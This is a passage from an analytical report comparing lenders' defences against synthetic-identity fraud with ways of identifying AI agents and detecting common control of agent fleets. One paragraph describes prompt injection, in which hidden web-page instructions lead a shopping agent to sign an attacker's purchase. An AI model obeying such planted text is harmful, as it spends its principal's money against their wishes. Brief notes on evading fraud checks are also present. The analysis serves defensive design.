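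- **Fees (15 of 16).** Customers had to estimate their volume and pay in advance, which encouraged them to ration checks. Several ran them only on riskier applicants. One said that other products, such as credit reports, cost about half as much, though a synthetic borrower can have a credit report too.
- **Unexplained refusals (10 of 16).** At the time a "no" gave no reason. It could mean fraud, a typing error or a married name that the applicant had never reported to the agency. Five companies added that they could not justify their decisions to bank examiners without knowing how the matching worked.
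- **Consent (8 of 16).** The required wording was hard to fit into a store's checkout system. It also had to name the lender, and a car buyer often applies through a dealer before anyone knows which lender will make the loan.

A more recent audit by the Social Security Administration's inspector general, *Report Finds SSA Could Improve the Administration of Its Programs* (2026), supports the complaint about refusals. It examined four systems that check outside data against Social Security records. They handled 13.9 billion transactions between fiscal 2021 and 2025 and found no match in 1.3 billion, or about 9 percent. In a sample of these, some failed because of minor name differences that the agency's staff or its other systems would have accepted. The audit covered the agency's data exchanges in general, so the 9 percent is not an error rate for lenders. It does show that an official check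 can wrongly return no match, a problem that mainly affects honest applicants.

### Cheaper checks and fuller answers

The Social Security Administration promised in March 2025 to cut fees by about a quarter and give fuller answers, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *Enhancements, cost reductions announced for Social Security verification system* (2025). The new prices took effect on April 7. Each per-check figure below is a fee from the agency's *electronic Consent Based Social Security Number Verification (eCBSV) Service* divided by the largest number of checks that fee covers.

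| Checks allowed per year | Annual fee | Lowest price per check |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (lowest tier) | $5,100 | 51 cents |
| 1 million | $470,000 | 47 cents |
| 10 million | $3,206,250 | 32 cents |
| 25 million | $5,165,625 | 21 cents |
| 200 million (highest tier) | $5,878,125 | 2.9 cents |

A customer in the lowest tier pays about 17 times as much per check as one that uses every check in the highest tier. A lender that makes only 1,000 checks pays $5.10 for each. This pricing favors intermediaries that pool the demand of many lenders. GAO had already found that 19 of the 22 customers that started or renewed a subscription in fiscal 2023 were such intermediaries, either service providers or credit bureaus.

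Even the highest of these unit prices is small compared with the losses. If one application in 200 is synthetic, the low end of SentiLink's range, a lender paying 51 cents per check spends about $102 for every synthetic applicant. Auriemma's average charge-off was more than $15,000. This comparison somewhat overstates the service's value, because lenders would have refused some of those applicants anyway and others would have borrowed less. But price alone probably doesn't explain why lenders use the service so sparingly. The fee table doesn't account for the effect of an extra consent step, which may lead honest customers to abandon an application.

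The service's finances have improved as use has fallen. The Social Security Administration's *Supporting Statement for Electronic Consent Based Social Security Number Verification (eCBSV)* puts the total cost through fiscal 2024 at $66.3 million, with $25.5 million still to recover, down from about $37 million a year earlier. The agency bases its fees on 21 paying customers and 58 million checks a year, a quarter fewer checks than in fiscal 2023. SentiLink alone screened about three times that many applications in the first half of 2026.

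The Social Security Administration began giving the fuller answers on May 31, 2025. Its *Addendum to the Supporting Statement* attributes the change to the GAO audit and requests from the financial industry. A lender told that only the date of birth failed can look for a typing error, while one told that the name failed too has more reason to suspect a case like Sam's.

It is harder to establish how much synthetic fraud the service prevents. GAO found that the agency had no performance goals for the service and suggested tracking the rate of synthetic fraud that lenders report. The revised user agreement makes independent evidence less likely because it bars customers from publishing any analysis or research on the results they receive.

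### What a match leaves open

A "yes" confirms that the three items belong together but not that the applicant is the person they describe, so someone who has bought a real adult's name, number and date of birth will pass. The user agreement states this limit explicitly and forbids lenders from advertising the check as identity verification or claiming that it will eliminate synthetic fraud.

The check therefore works against synthetic identities but does almost nothing against ordinary identity theft. If lenders used it on every application, some fraudsters would presumably switch from inventing people to impersonating real ones. That would shift part of the harm to real people, who could at least notice the fraud and complain.

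Fuller answers create a different problem. Agency officials warned GAO in 2024 that details about the matching process could help a fraudster adjust false information until it passed. To see how much those details could help, suppose a fraudster has a real Social Security number, a list of 20 names that might go with it, and the holder's year of birth but not the exact date.

- With a bare "no", he may have to try every name with every date, which is 20 × 365 = 7,300 combinations.
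- If the answer identifies the item that failed, each attempt tests a name and a date separately. He needs at most 365 attempts.

The agency responded by forbidding lenders to tell applicants which item failed. That helps only if the lenders' staff and software don't reveal it. A form that asks the applicant to re-enter only a date of birth shows that the date of birth was wrong. Hundreds of attempts on one number should also raise suspicion if somebody is counting them.

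A fraudster who controls a company with access to the service would see the answers directly. Officials told GAO that they could not penalize a company that connected for malicious purposes and dissolved before an audit. Under the revised agreement, a company that dissolves must hand over three years of consent forms within 30 days, but a sham company like those in the New Jersey case would have little reason to comply. The revision also gave auditors five years instead of three to first inspect the lenders that intermediaries serve. The agency considered this an acceptable risk because only 8 percent of earlier audits had found violations.

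### How an agent signs a request

Most proposals for identifying agents rely on digital signatures. The operator creates two mathematically related keys, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may see. When the agent places an order, its software uses the private key to compute a signature from selected parts of the request, such as the website's address and the time. The website obtains the public key and uses it to check the signature. The check fails if anyone has altered those parts of the request or signed with a different key. An expiry time and a number that is valid only once stop an eavesdropper from resending the order.

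A private key is easier to keep secret than a Social Security number. An applicant has to reveal the number to every lender, employer and hospital that asks for it, and a breach at any of them exposes it. An agent can prove that it holds a private key without revealing the key, so no matter how many signatures a website checks, it has no data that a thief could use to forge another.

A valid signature shows only that the request came from something with access to the private key. The website still needs a reason to trust that key, and the reason depends on the scheme.

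Under Web Bot Auth, a proposal that engineers have been developing through the internet standards process, an operator publishes its public keys on its own website, and each signed request points to them. A ticket seller can then confirm that an order came from software whose key a particular domain has published. That is valuable evidence if the domain belongs to a well-known company, but the seller learns very little if somebody registered the domain yesterday.

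Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, applies the same kind of signature to shopping. Visa decides which agents to admit, and merchants check signatures against the keys of admitted agents. The signature also covers a label that shows whether the agent is browsing or ready to pay. The request can include details that help the merchant recognize a returning customer. How much a merchant can trust an admitted agent depends on how well Visa vetted it.

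### A register of agents

The Agent Name Service is the closest equivalent to a public register. In *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*, Courtney, Narajala and colleagues (2026) tie each agent to an internet domain. An operator applies to a registration authority, which asks it to prove that it controls the domain by placing a code in the domain's records or on its website. The authority then issues a certificate for a name that combines the domain with the agent's version number, and records the registration in a log where entries can be added but not changed.

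The operator must register the agent again, under a new version number, whenever it changes the agent's software. The domain stays the same, so a record of good conduct can continue across versions while the log records when each one began. Clients choose among three levels of checking. The lowest relies on certificates alone, the middle one also compares them with the domain's own records, and the highest also checks the log.

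The design partly addresses the sale of identities. The authority repeats the test of control at each renewal and new version, and a monitoring service checks for changes in the domain's registered holder. If control has changed, the authority must revoke the earlier registration. This would catch a buyer who takes over the domain openly, but not one who buys the company that owns it or pays the old owner to leave everything in the old name.

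Courtney and colleagues motivate the scheme with the example of a payment agent that is instructed to wire $50,000 to a supplier's invoicing agent. An attacker has registered a domain that resembles the supplier's and obtained a valid certificate for it. Ordinary certificates do not expose the fraud, because the attacker controls the look-alike domain.

Minimum registration with the Agent Name Service would not expose it either, because the attacker can supply everything required: a domain, a version, a network address for the agent and a request for a certificate. A link to the principal, such as the code that identifies a registered company, is optional, though it improves the agent's score. The payment agent is protected only if it requires that link or already has the supplier's correct domain.

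In a second example, a supplier's agent passes a security audit, and the supplier then switches it to a different model. The log proves which version the supplier declared and when. If the supplier doesn't declare the switch, the certificate remains valid and the log has no record of the change.

The Linux Foundation (2026), which hosts many open software projects, took on the service in November 2026 with the backing of 11 organizations. The project's site, Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, describes the published specifications as drafts and leaves the rules for what an identified agent may do to each application. Courtney works for GoDaddy, which sells domain names and would benefit if every agent needed one. Domains are already the internet's most widely used system of names, so this interest doesn't count against the design, but it is a reason to examine the claim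 that domains are the right foundation.

The draft also claims that regulators are moving toward mandatory proof of agent identity. It cites the European Union's AI Act and a request for public comments on agent security that NIST, the US standards agency, issued in early 2026. This evidence is weak because a request for comments imposes no duty, and the cited article of the AI Act is about telling people they are dealing with an AI system, which an operator can do without proving who it is.

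### Proofs about the program

Two technical methods could catch the undeclared switch. The first uses trusted hardware. When the agent's program starts, a chip hashes it and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in. A website compares this hash with the hash of the approved program. The website's owner no longer has to trust the operator about what is running, but does have to trust the manufacturer and the person who published the approved hash.

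The second method uses a zero-knowledge proof instead of a chip. The proof shows that a particular program produced a particular result, without revealing the private data that went into it or requiring the verifier to run the program again. Binding Agent ID, a 2025 research proposal, builds an identity system on this method. It treats the program itself as the agent's identity, links the operator to it through a biometric check and keeps the registration on a blockchain. If the operator changes the code, the proof no longer matches the registered identity.

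This goes further than the behavioral test that Ramil and colleagues proposed, because a substitute cannot pass merely by acting normally. But producing such a proof takes far more computing than running the program, especially for large AI models. An agent may avoid this extra computing by sending its questions to a model that another company hosts. The proof then shows only that the agent's own program sent a question and used the reply, so the host still has to vouch for the model that answered.

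Neither method shows that the program is safe or that its instructions are honest. An approved shopping agent runs the same code whether it buys tickets for a fan or a scalper. If someone runs fifty copies of the agent, each copy will produce a valid proof.

| Evidence | Who vouches for it | What a valid result shows | What a cheat can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Security match | A government agency | Three details belong to one person | Use a real person's stolen details |
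| Web Bot Auth signature | The holder of a domain | The request came from a key that the domain publishes | Register a new domain |
| Trusted Agent Protocol signature | Visa | The request came from an agent that Visa admitted | Use an admitted agent for a dishonest purpose |
| Agent Name Service registration | A registration authority | The operator controlled the domain and declared this version | Run a version it did not declare |
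| Proof of the running program | A chip maker or a mathematical proof | This program ran | Give the program dishonest instructions |

### Does the lenders' argument carry over?

The case for checking agents as lenders check applicants depends on three premises:

1. There is an authoritative issuer, so a business knows whom to ask and can rely on the answer.
2. The issuer gives each party only one record.
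3. It is hard to use a record that belongs to someone else.

If all three premises were true, a valid record would show where an agent came from and that its principal was not already in the queue under another name. In lending, the first premise is secure, the second is nearly secure and the third is weak, but the pattern is different for agents.

Only the Social Security Administration issues Social Security numbers, so a "no" from the agency is evidence against an identity. The Agent Name Service is designed to let any organization run a registration authority with its own log. An agent missing from one log may therefore appear in another, and an honest agent may appear in none. The draft anticipates a list of compliant authorities, but someone would have to decide which ones to include. TRUSTe's history suggests that authorities competing for customers by asking few questions could register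 untrustworthy agents.

Some issuers do have authority over narrower facts. Visa knows which agents it has admitted, and a developer knows the hash of a model it has released. The domain name system assigns each name to one holder at a time. A business can rely on these facts as long as it does not infer more from them. The holder of a domain may be a stranger with no assets, and Visa's list is no use to a website that doesn't accept Visa.

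The Social Security Administration generally assigns each person one number for life, with exceptions for a few situations, including domestic violence and continuing harm from identity theft. It does not reassign old numbers. To pass the agency's check 7,000 times, the New Jersey ring would have needed the matching details of 7,000 real people.

No comparable limit applies to agents. The owner of one domain can create unlimited subdomains for free and register an agent under each. A careful website operator could group those subdomains together, so a fraudster might prefer separate domains. At about $10 a year each, 7,000 domains would cost $70,000 a year, while the ring spent millions of dollars maintaining its invented people.

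Requiring a company code would make it harder to register many identities, since each company has only one code. But one person can own many companies, which is also the weakness of the A-corp registry. The premise fails for agents, and better cryptography would not fix it, because all 7,000 registrations could be genuine. Another approach is a credential that each person can obtain only once.

An agent's identity record can be harder for someone else to use than a person's. A fraudster could buy a stolen Social Security number for $1, and the holder has no practical way to take it back. An agent's private key can stay inside a chip that signs requests but never releases the key, and an operator that suspects theft can revoke the key and create another.

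Those protections work against a thief, but not against an owner who wants to share the identity. Someone who lends out a Social Security number risks debts and a damaged credit record for decades. But the owner of an agent's key can let a stranger send orders through the agent, collect a fee and abandon the key when complaints arrive. Keeping the key in a chip that never releases it doesn't prevent this, because the stranger needs only the signatures.

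An attacker may not need the owner's cooperation either. An agent reading a web page can encounter hidden instructions to buy something else, and if it follows them, it will sign the attacker's order with its own key. The registration, the signature and the proof of the program will all be valid. To catch the substitution, the seller would need evidence that the principal authorized this particular purchase, which credentials that delegate authority are meant to provide.

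## Identity graphs and the search for common control

A lender that checks applications one at a time cannot see that the same person sent fifty of them. Each may pass, just as fifty copied agents can each present a valid key. To find out who is behind the applications, the lender has to compare them with each other. The usual tool is an identity graph, a network that links records sharing details such as an address, phone or device. To expose the 2013 ring, the graph would have had to cover many lenders.

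### From records to a graph

Statisticians learned to match records for tasks such as counting each person once in a census. Binette and Steorts (2020), in *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution*, describe the usual sequence. Software first standardizes the records, so that "Main St W." and "Main Street West" agree. It then sorts them into blocks that share a trait, such as year of birth, and compares only records in the same block, because 10 million records would otherwise make about 50 trillion pairs. Next it decides which pairs match. A census office would then merge the matching records, while a fraud team keeps them separate, draws links between them and looks for clusters that no ordinary family or workplace would produce.

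Binette and Steorts describe the first computerized attempt to match records, a 1959 project that linked 34,138 births in British Columbia to 114,471 marriages. Typing errors and varied spellings meant that no single detail was reliable, so the researchers grouped surnames by sound and weighed the other details together. The method found about 98.3 percent of the true matches, and about 0.7 percent of its links were wrong. But the parents in those records had no reason to hide the connection, whereas a fraudster chooses which details two applications share.

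### What a shared detail is worth

In 1969 the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter turned this weighing of details into a formal theory. Splink's *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a guide to a free matching program, explains it with two probabilities. In the search for common control they are:

- **m**, the chance that a detail agrees when two records share a controller;
- **u**, the chance that it agrees when they do not.

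A detail that agrees has a match weight of log2(m/u), and each extra point doubles the odds of a common controller. A detail that differs has a weight of log2((1 − m)/(1 − u)), a formula that also appears in the Arizona Department of Health Services' *IWeb Administrator Guide*. The figures below are illustrative.

| Detail | m | u | Weight if it agrees | Weight if it differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
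| Phone number | 0.9 | 0.0001 | 13.1 | −3.3 |
| Surname | 0.95 | 0.01 | 6.6 | −4.3 |

A shared phone number is stronger evidence of a match because strangers almost never have the same one. Rare values of the same detail are also stronger evidence than common ones, so two records with the first name Xander are more likely to match than two with the first name John.

The weights add to a starting value that reflects how common matches are. If one pair of applications in a million has a common controller, the starting value is −19.9. A shared phone raises it to −6.8, a probability of 0.9 percent. If the pair also shares a surname, the total rises to −0.2, or 46 percent. Fellegi and Sunter proposed two cutoffs, with software linking pairs above the upper one, rejecting pairs below the lower one, and leaving the rest for people to review.

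Adding the weights is correct only if the details are independent, and often they are not. Separate applicants who share a phone are usually relatives. If six in ten of them also share a surname, u for the surname is 0.6 instead of 0.01 once the phone has matched. A matching surname then adds only 0.7 points, and the probability drops from 46 percent to 1.4 percent. A lender that ignored this dependence would investigate many families.

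The surname's m of 0.95 is also based on one person applying twice. A ring gives its invented people different surnames, so for a ring m is hardly higher than u and the weight is close to zero. Phones, addresses and bank accounts remain useful evidence, because the ring has to receive its calls, mail and money somewhere.

### A test on real credit applications

Lenders and their suppliers seldom publish how well such systems work. *Resilient Identity Crime Detection* (Phua, Smith-Miles and colleagues, 2012) is an exception. The study is dated, since the journal received it in 2009, but it used several million real applications that 31 organizations had sent to a credit bureau over 13 months. The researchers selected 19 identity details, including names, addresses, phone numbers and dates of birth. Lenders had confirmed fraud in fewer than 1 percent of the applications.

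In the study's example, two applications in the names of John Smith and Joan Smith share an address, home phone and date of birth. They could come from a fraudster reusing details, from twins, or from one person who mistyped a first name. Phua and colleagues combined two methods to tell these cases apart.

One method, communal detection, compares each new application with recent ones and links any two that agree on at least three details. It ignores exact copies that arrive from the same organization within a short time, because these are probably data errors. The set of details that agree defines the link's type. Married couples, for instance, tend to share an address, a phone and a surname. The most frequent types go onto a list of presumably innocent relationships, which the system rebuilds every month. The system reduces the score of any link whose type is on the list, and reduces it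 more for more common types. With 19 equally weighted details, a link between two applications that share four of them scores 4/19, or about 0.21. If the link's type is the most common on a list of 100, the system divides that score by 100. An application's total also includes part of the scores of the earlier applications it links to.

The other method, spike detection, looks for a single value, such as one phone number, that suddenly appears more often. It catches a fraudster who repeats only one or two details, too few for a communal link. It also measures how informative each detail has been and passes the results to communal detection as weights.

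The researchers scored each version with the F-measure, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of alerts that are correct) with recall (the share of frauds found). The rows below use different alert cutoffs.

| Version | F-measure |
|---|---|
| Communal detection without the list of innocent relationships | Below 0.09 |
| Communal detection with the list | Above 0.10 |
| The same, with settings that adjust to incoming applications | Above 0.16 |
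| Spike detection on the two best details | About 0.10 |
| Both methods combined, with the best settings | Above 0.23 |
| Best of five standard classifiers trained on known frauds | Above 0.08 |

Much of the benefit came from knowing which links are innocent. Without the list, there were about 10 percent more false positives. The results also varied by lender. Among the five largest organizations, the combined system scored above 0.22 at one and just above 0.05 at another.

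Even the best score was low, at about 0.25. That could mean that a quarter of the alerts were correct and the system found a quarter of the frauds, or that 15 percent of the alerts were correct and it found three-quarters of the frauds. Phua and colleagues kept the separate figures confidential.

Real-world precision would probably have been worse. The researchers had discarded 90 percent of the applications that had no fraud label, to make the known frauds less rare. Restoring them could produce about ten times as many false alarms, which would reduce a precision of 25 percent to about 3 percent. The test also used past applications, so the fraudsters had no chance to adapt. However, the lenders had missed or failed to report some frauds, so some of the apparent false alarms were probably frauds.

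### Later graph methods

Research on graph methods has grown since then, but the newer public studies mostly address related problems. *Relational Graph Modeling for Credit Default Prediction* (2026) predicts which borrowers will default, not which are invented. *Payroll Fraud Detection in Synthetic HR/ERP Graphs* (2026) uses simulated companies. Its red flags include a bank account shared by two payees and a phone that a new payee shares with an employee, unless it is an office phone. *TRAVELFRAUDBENCH* (2026) points out that the most common public test sets do not mark which accounts belong to the same ring. Researchers can use them to measure how well a model spots a bad account, but not how well it finds the whole ring.

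*Fraud Detection Through Large-Scale Graph Clustering with Heterogeneous Link Transformation* (Liu, 2025) is the closest recent test on real data, covering 25 million accounts at an online payment company. The method separates hard links, such as a shared phone, bank account or national ID, from soft links, such as a shared device or internet address. It treats all accounts joined by hard links as one party, which reduces the accounts to 7.7 million groups. It then uses the soft links to look for clusters among these groups.

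Liu reports that this found about twice as many of the known fraudulent accounts as hard links alone. Some clusters shared devices and internet addresses but no hard links, which Liu interprets as synthetic identities whose makers had avoided reusing personal details. This is useful evidence that fraud rings leave traces outside the application form. However, Liu describes precision in this comparison as high without giving a percentage, and states two different minimum cluster sizes, two and five, so the results are hard to compare with the 2012 figures.

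Treating every hard link as proof of one party is risky, because families share phones and one wrong link can join two large groups. Liu's largest group contained 847 accounts, and shared contact numbers might produce a group like that. *Detect and prevent banking application fraud*, from the vendor SAS, describes an Asia Pacific bank where 60,000 contact numbers pointed to immigration agents, 2,500 to the branch that took the application and 1,500 to a meat processing plant. SAS presents these as signs of fraud, and some may be, but immigrants also use agents, branch staff fill in forms for customers, and workers at a meat plant may give their employer's number.

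### Applying the formula to agents

Suppose the ticket seller receives orders from 1,000 agents. One buyer controls 50 of them, and the other 950 act for separate customers. The agents form 499,500 pairs, of which 1,225 share a controller, so a randomly chosen pair has a 0.25 percent chance of sharing one. The table shows how one piece of evidence changes that chance, again with illustrative figures.

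| What the two agents share | m | u | Weight | Chance of a common controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same AI model | 1 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 0.8% |
| A funding account that strangers hardly ever share | 0.8 | 0.0001 | 13.0 | 95% |
| A funding account at a wallet company that pays for one agent in ten | 0.8 | 0.1 | 3.0 | 1.9% |

Sharing a model is weak evidence that two agents are under common control, because many unrelated agents use the popular models. This is a problem for the suggestion in *Toward Web 4.0* that model fingerprints could be used to tell agents apart as separate parties. Sharing a funding source can be strong evidence, but only if the seller knows what kind of account the money came from.

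An m of 1 also requires the buyer to run all fifty agents on the same model. If he divides them among five models, most pairs will not match even on the model. An agent's controller can lower m for any detail that is easy to change, whereas people in a census do not choose their birth dates to avoid being matched.

### Links that others can observe

Several kinds of evidence could connect agents, and different companies hold them.

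| Link | Who can see it | Why honest parties might share it |
|---|---|---|
| Signing key or domain | Any website that checks signatures | One company runs agents for many customers |
| Payment source | The payment company, or anyone if the payment is on a public blockchain | A wallet company funds all its customers' agents |
| Hosting | The hosting company sees the account, a website only the network address | Many customers rent from the same host |
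| Timing | The website and the payment company | A sale opens to everyone at the same moment |
| Writing and decisions | The website, and in more detail the company that hosts the model | The agents have the same model and standard instructions |

A shared key is good evidence that two agents have the same controller. Different keys are almost no evidence of separate controllers, because new keys are easy to generate and a careful controller will give each agent its own. A similar writing style is weak evidence of common control, because copies of a popular shopping agent will sound alike whoever sent them.

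The clearest measurement of common control came from a security lapse at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that claimed to have 1.5 million agents. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the security firm Wiz, reports that the site's database was open to the public and that the agents had only 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each. Fortune (2026) quotes a Wiz researcher's conclusion that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots". The number of people may be even smaller if some had several owner accounts. Moltbook's records linked the agents to their owners, but other users could not see those records.

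Public blockchains let outside researchers try the same thing. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied x402, a system in which an agent signs a payment in digital dollars and an intermediary called a facilitator posts it to a blockchain. They examined 136.7 million payments over 280 days on one blockchain, Base, and grouped wallets that had received money from the same funder or whose addresses had the same unusual ending.

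Twenty-one percent of the payments went from a wallet back to itself or circulated inside a completely closed group. Another 64 percent stayed within a linked group, and 15 percent went to anyone outside. It takes 112 wallets to account for more than half of the payments if each wallet counts as a separate party, but three operators after the wallets are grouped.

In the case of one operator, lnpay, the researchers could see that a funder put in $10,000 and supplied 337 wallets with identical amounts of $40 or $50. These wallets made 31.6 million payments to a single central wallet, which sent 98 percent of what it received back to the funder. Timing revealed other operators. Seventy percent of one operator's payers made their first payment on the same day. Among the intermediaries, nine addresses each carried between 3.24 and 3.26 percent of all payments. These shares are far too even for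 competitors and suggest that one company was dividing up its own traffic.

Ling and colleagues hold that common funding by itself never establishes a single controller, because wallet companies also fund many customers' agents from one account. Regular timing is weaker evidence than it would be among people, because honest agents are automated too. The test they trust most is whether money reaches someone outside the group. That works for fake payments, but it would not help the ticket seller, whose payments all come from outside buyers. The seller would instead have to check whether the tickets end up with one person.

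Registration records are harder to interpret. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 173,473 agents registered on three blockchains under a standard called ERC-8004. On Ethereum, 1 percent of the owners' wallets held 58.5 percent of the agents. Some of the biggest wallets belonged to platforms that register agents for others, so this concentration doesn't necessarily mean that a few people control large fleets. On Base, an account associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 agents and passed 6,909 of them on to different addresses.

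On a third blockchain, BNB Smart Chain, ownership appeared much more even, with the top 1 percent of wallets holding 12 percent of the agents. But two standard texts accounted for 85 percent of the usable descriptions. Either many customers had used the same tool to create their agents, or a few controllers had opened a separate wallet for each agent. Ownership data alone cannot show which happened, because opening a new wallet is free. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) found 605 separate wallets behind a sample of 746 agents under the same standard, but the number of people behind those wallets is likewise unknown.

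### Reuse and its limits

Linking agents this way makes sense if their controllers reuse things that are hard to replace, honest parties seldom share those things, and somebody has enough records to notice the reuse.

Phua and colleagues argued that inventing a person is easy but getting that person approved is hard, so a fraudster will reuse an identity that has already worked. Kurshan and Shen (2021) argue similarly in *Graph Computing for Financial Crime and Fraud Detection* that financial criminals in general save effort by repeating an attack, and that graph methods can detect the repetition.

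Someone who controls several agents has much less need to reuse visible details than a synthetic identity fraudster does, because names, keys, wallets and copies of the software are free or nearly free. The money and computing power to run the agents still have to come from somewhere, so payment and hosting records are the most promising places to look for common control.

The blockchain studies probably make common control look easier to detect than it will be. The x402 system did not penalize lnpay for running 337 wallets, so lnpay had little reason to disguise where the wallets' money came from. In another case, three wallets that made nearly all of the self-payments had received their first money from two cryptocurrency exchanges. An exchange serves many unrelated customers, so the funding showed very little about who controlled the wallets. They attracted attention because they paid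 themselves and then all stopped within the same two seconds. Their controller could have avoided stopping them together by adding a random delay.

If websites start to refuse agents that share a funder, controllers will use more funders. A shared funder would still be useful evidence of common control if funders are hard to add, for example because each funding account has to pass a bank's identity check. The lenders' experience suggests that some fraudsters would go to this trouble, as the 2013 ring did for its addresses.

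### Honest agents with the same supplier

Legitimate sharing of attributes is a bigger problem for agents than for loan applicants. Most applicants have their own phone and address, and those who share them are usually relatives. But a single supplier may give thousands of unrelated customers agents with the same model, host, instructions and wallet provider.

If two agents from the ticket sale have all four attributes in common, the weights are 1.7 for the model, 4.2 for the host (m 0.9, u 0.05), 5.5 for the standard instructions (m 0.9, u 0.02) and 3.0 for the wallet company. Their sum of 14.4 raises the chance of a common controller from 0.25 percent to 98 percent. But all four matches may occur because both customers bought the same shopping service. If one agent in fifty uses that service, sharing it is worth 5.5 points, and the chance of a common controller is only 10 percent. Adding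 all four weights would count the same evidence four times, and the seller could treat two strangers as one customer.

The list of innocent relationships was meant to prevent this mistake in 2012, and agents need a similar list. A seller could keep a list of known suppliers and ignore whatever their customers have in common. It could then ask the supplier whether two agents belong to the same customer account. The supplier can answer without naming the customer, and its answer is more useful than any comparison of models or writing styles.

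The seller then has to trust the supplier. The 2013 ring set up sham companies to vouch for its invented people, and someone who controls a thousand agents could set up a shopping service with a thousand invented customers. The 2012 method has a related weakness. It treats common patterns as innocent, so a fraudster who imitated married couples would get the same reduction as real couples. Phua and colleagues tried to limit this by changing the list and the system's settings over time, so fraudsters could not easily predict them.

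### Who has enough records

The 2012 study was possible because 31 organizations sent their applications to one bureau. One lender might have seen only John Smith and another only Joan Smith. The agent economy has no equivalent bureau. A ticket seller sees only its own orders, a hosting company only its own customers, and a card network only its own payments.

Public blockchains are the exception, which is why most of the measurements come from them. They show every transfer to everyone, but they don't show who owns a wallet or cover agents that pay by card. Some private companies also see many transactions. The largest x402 facilitator on Base handled 63.5 percent of the payments, so it is better placed than any seller to notice common control. It also has a detailed record of what honest people's agents buy.

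Companies that hold such data cannot easily share it. *Benchmarking Fraud Detectors on Private Graph Data* (Goldberg, Fanti and colleagues, 2025) shows that even publishing test results can reveal private information. Suppose a company lets outsiders submit fraud detectors, runs them on its private graph and publishes each one's accuracy. An attacker submits a program that first checks whether two particular people are linked. If they are, the program runs a good detector, and if not, it guesses at random. The attacker can then infer from the published accuracy whether the link exists. In the paper, a simulated version of this attack on a face recognition test identified 98 percent of the people in the private data without a false match.

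The standard defense is to add random noise to the published result. A little noise is enough for an ordinary table, where changing one person's row changes only that person's score, but changing one person's links in a graph can change everyone's scores. The graph therefore needs so much noise that it can hide the result. Goldberg and colleagues found that the existing alternatives also lost too much accuracy to be useful. Their study is about testing detectors, not companies pooling their records, but pooling would expose more data.

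A narrower exchange may be enough for some purposes. The ticket seller could send a payment company the references for fifty orders and receive only the number of separate customers behind them. Neither side would have to share its whole graph. But each payment company could count only its own customers. A buyer who split fifty agents among ten companies would appear as ten customers and could buy forty tickets instead of four.

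## Velocity checks and activity at machine speed

An identity graph can show that ten credit applications share an address. A velocity check shows whether they arrived over ten years or in one afternoon. The timing matters because many fraudsters hurry to exploit a weakness before anyone notices it. Speed is weaker evidence against an AI agent, since legitimate software is fast too, but many new identities appearing suddenly may still suggest fraud.

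### How a velocity check works

A velocity check counts how often a detail or an applicant appears within a set time and compares the count with what is normal. Its designer chooses the detail to count, the time window, the normal rate and the threshold that triggers an alarm. Spike detection in the 2012 study of credit applications is an example.

Sajja (2026), in *Synthetic Tabular Generators Fail to Preserve Behavioral Fraud Patterns*, lists eight typical rules for payment cards, including these five:

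| What the rule measures for one card | Window | Alarm if the result is |
|---|---|---|
| Transactions | 1 hour | More than 3 |
| Failed transactions | 1 hour | More than 2 |
| Different merchants | 24 hours | More than 5 |
| Different internet addresses | 24 hours | More than 3 |
| Largest payment divided by the median payment | 30 days | More than 3 |

Fraud teams use several time windows at once. A short window reveals the burst of small purchases a thief makes to test a stolen card, which might disappear in a monthly total, while a long window reveals slower activity. *GPT-Guided Monte Carlo Tree Search for Symbolic Regression in Financial Fraud Detection* (2024) describes counts and sums over eleven windows, from 15 minutes to 90 days.

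A simple way to set the threshold is to use the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each count when events happen independently at a constant average rate. If the average number of events in a window is λ, the probability of exactly k events is e^(−λ) × λ^k ÷ k!.

Suppose an ordinary address produces 0.02 credit applications a week, or about one a year. The probability of three or more in the same week is

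1 − e^(−0.02) × (1 + 0.02 + 0.02²/2) ≈ 0.0000013,

or 1.3 in a million. A credit bureau that watches 100 million such addresses should expect about 130 false alarms a week.

| Applications needed for an alarm | Chance per address per week | False alarms per week among 100 million addresses |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 197 in a million | 19,700 |
| 3 | 1.3 in a million | 130 |
| 4 | 0.0066 in a million | 0.7 |

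A small team could investigate 130 addresses a week but not 19,700. Real addresses would produce more false alarms than this, because they do not all have the same normal rate. If 200 households share one street address, the building averages four applications a week and receives three or more in about 76 percent of weeks. Applications are also not fully independent, since a couple who have just moved may apply for several store cards in one weekend.

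A better check compares each address with its own past. *Dual-Scale Relational Graph Transformers for Ecosystem-Aware Fraud Detection* (2026) does this for overall traffic. It subtracts the daily average for the past 90 days from the daily average for the past week, then divides the difference by the square root of the 90-day average, which is the standard deviation of a Poisson count with that mean. Applied to single addresses, the method would stop the apartment building from triggering an alarm every week, but it needs a history, which a new address does not have.

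### Applications spread across lenders

A fraudster who applies once to each of twelve lenders in a day appears only once in each lender's count. Equifax's *How Loan Stacking Can Impact Lenders and Consumers* (2026) defines loan stacking as taking out loans from several lenders at once without intending to repay. Its example is someone who opens three credit cards in one day, before the first appears on the credit report. Fraudsters do the same with phone companies, getting an expensive handset from each on a payment plan.

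Equifax uses the term "clean fraud" when the identity behind the loans looks legitimate, according to the Miami Herald. The applicant can have a high credit score, and no lender can see the applications other lenders received that day.

A credit bureau can see them if it counts applications instead of loans. A new loan can take weeks to reach a credit report, but the bureau learns of an application as soon as the lender asks about the applicant. Equifax's *Why Choose Loan Stacking Intercept?* describes a service that looks for matching applications over periods from 24 hours to 30 days. The service flags cases where several lenders receive requests for the same type of loan within a very short time. An honest car buyer who compares offers from several lenders can produce the same pattern, so the bureau also needs to know the normal rate for comparison shopping.

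Equifax has published little evidence about how well this works. In *A Layered Defense Against First-Party Fraud*, Alan and Singh (2026) report that one of the company's newer models was three times better than a traditional credit score at catching loan stacking in an internal test. A credit score is a weak baseline because it reflects past payments and was not designed to detect a plan to default. Alan and Singh do not report what share of loan stackers the model caught or how many honest borrowers it flagged.

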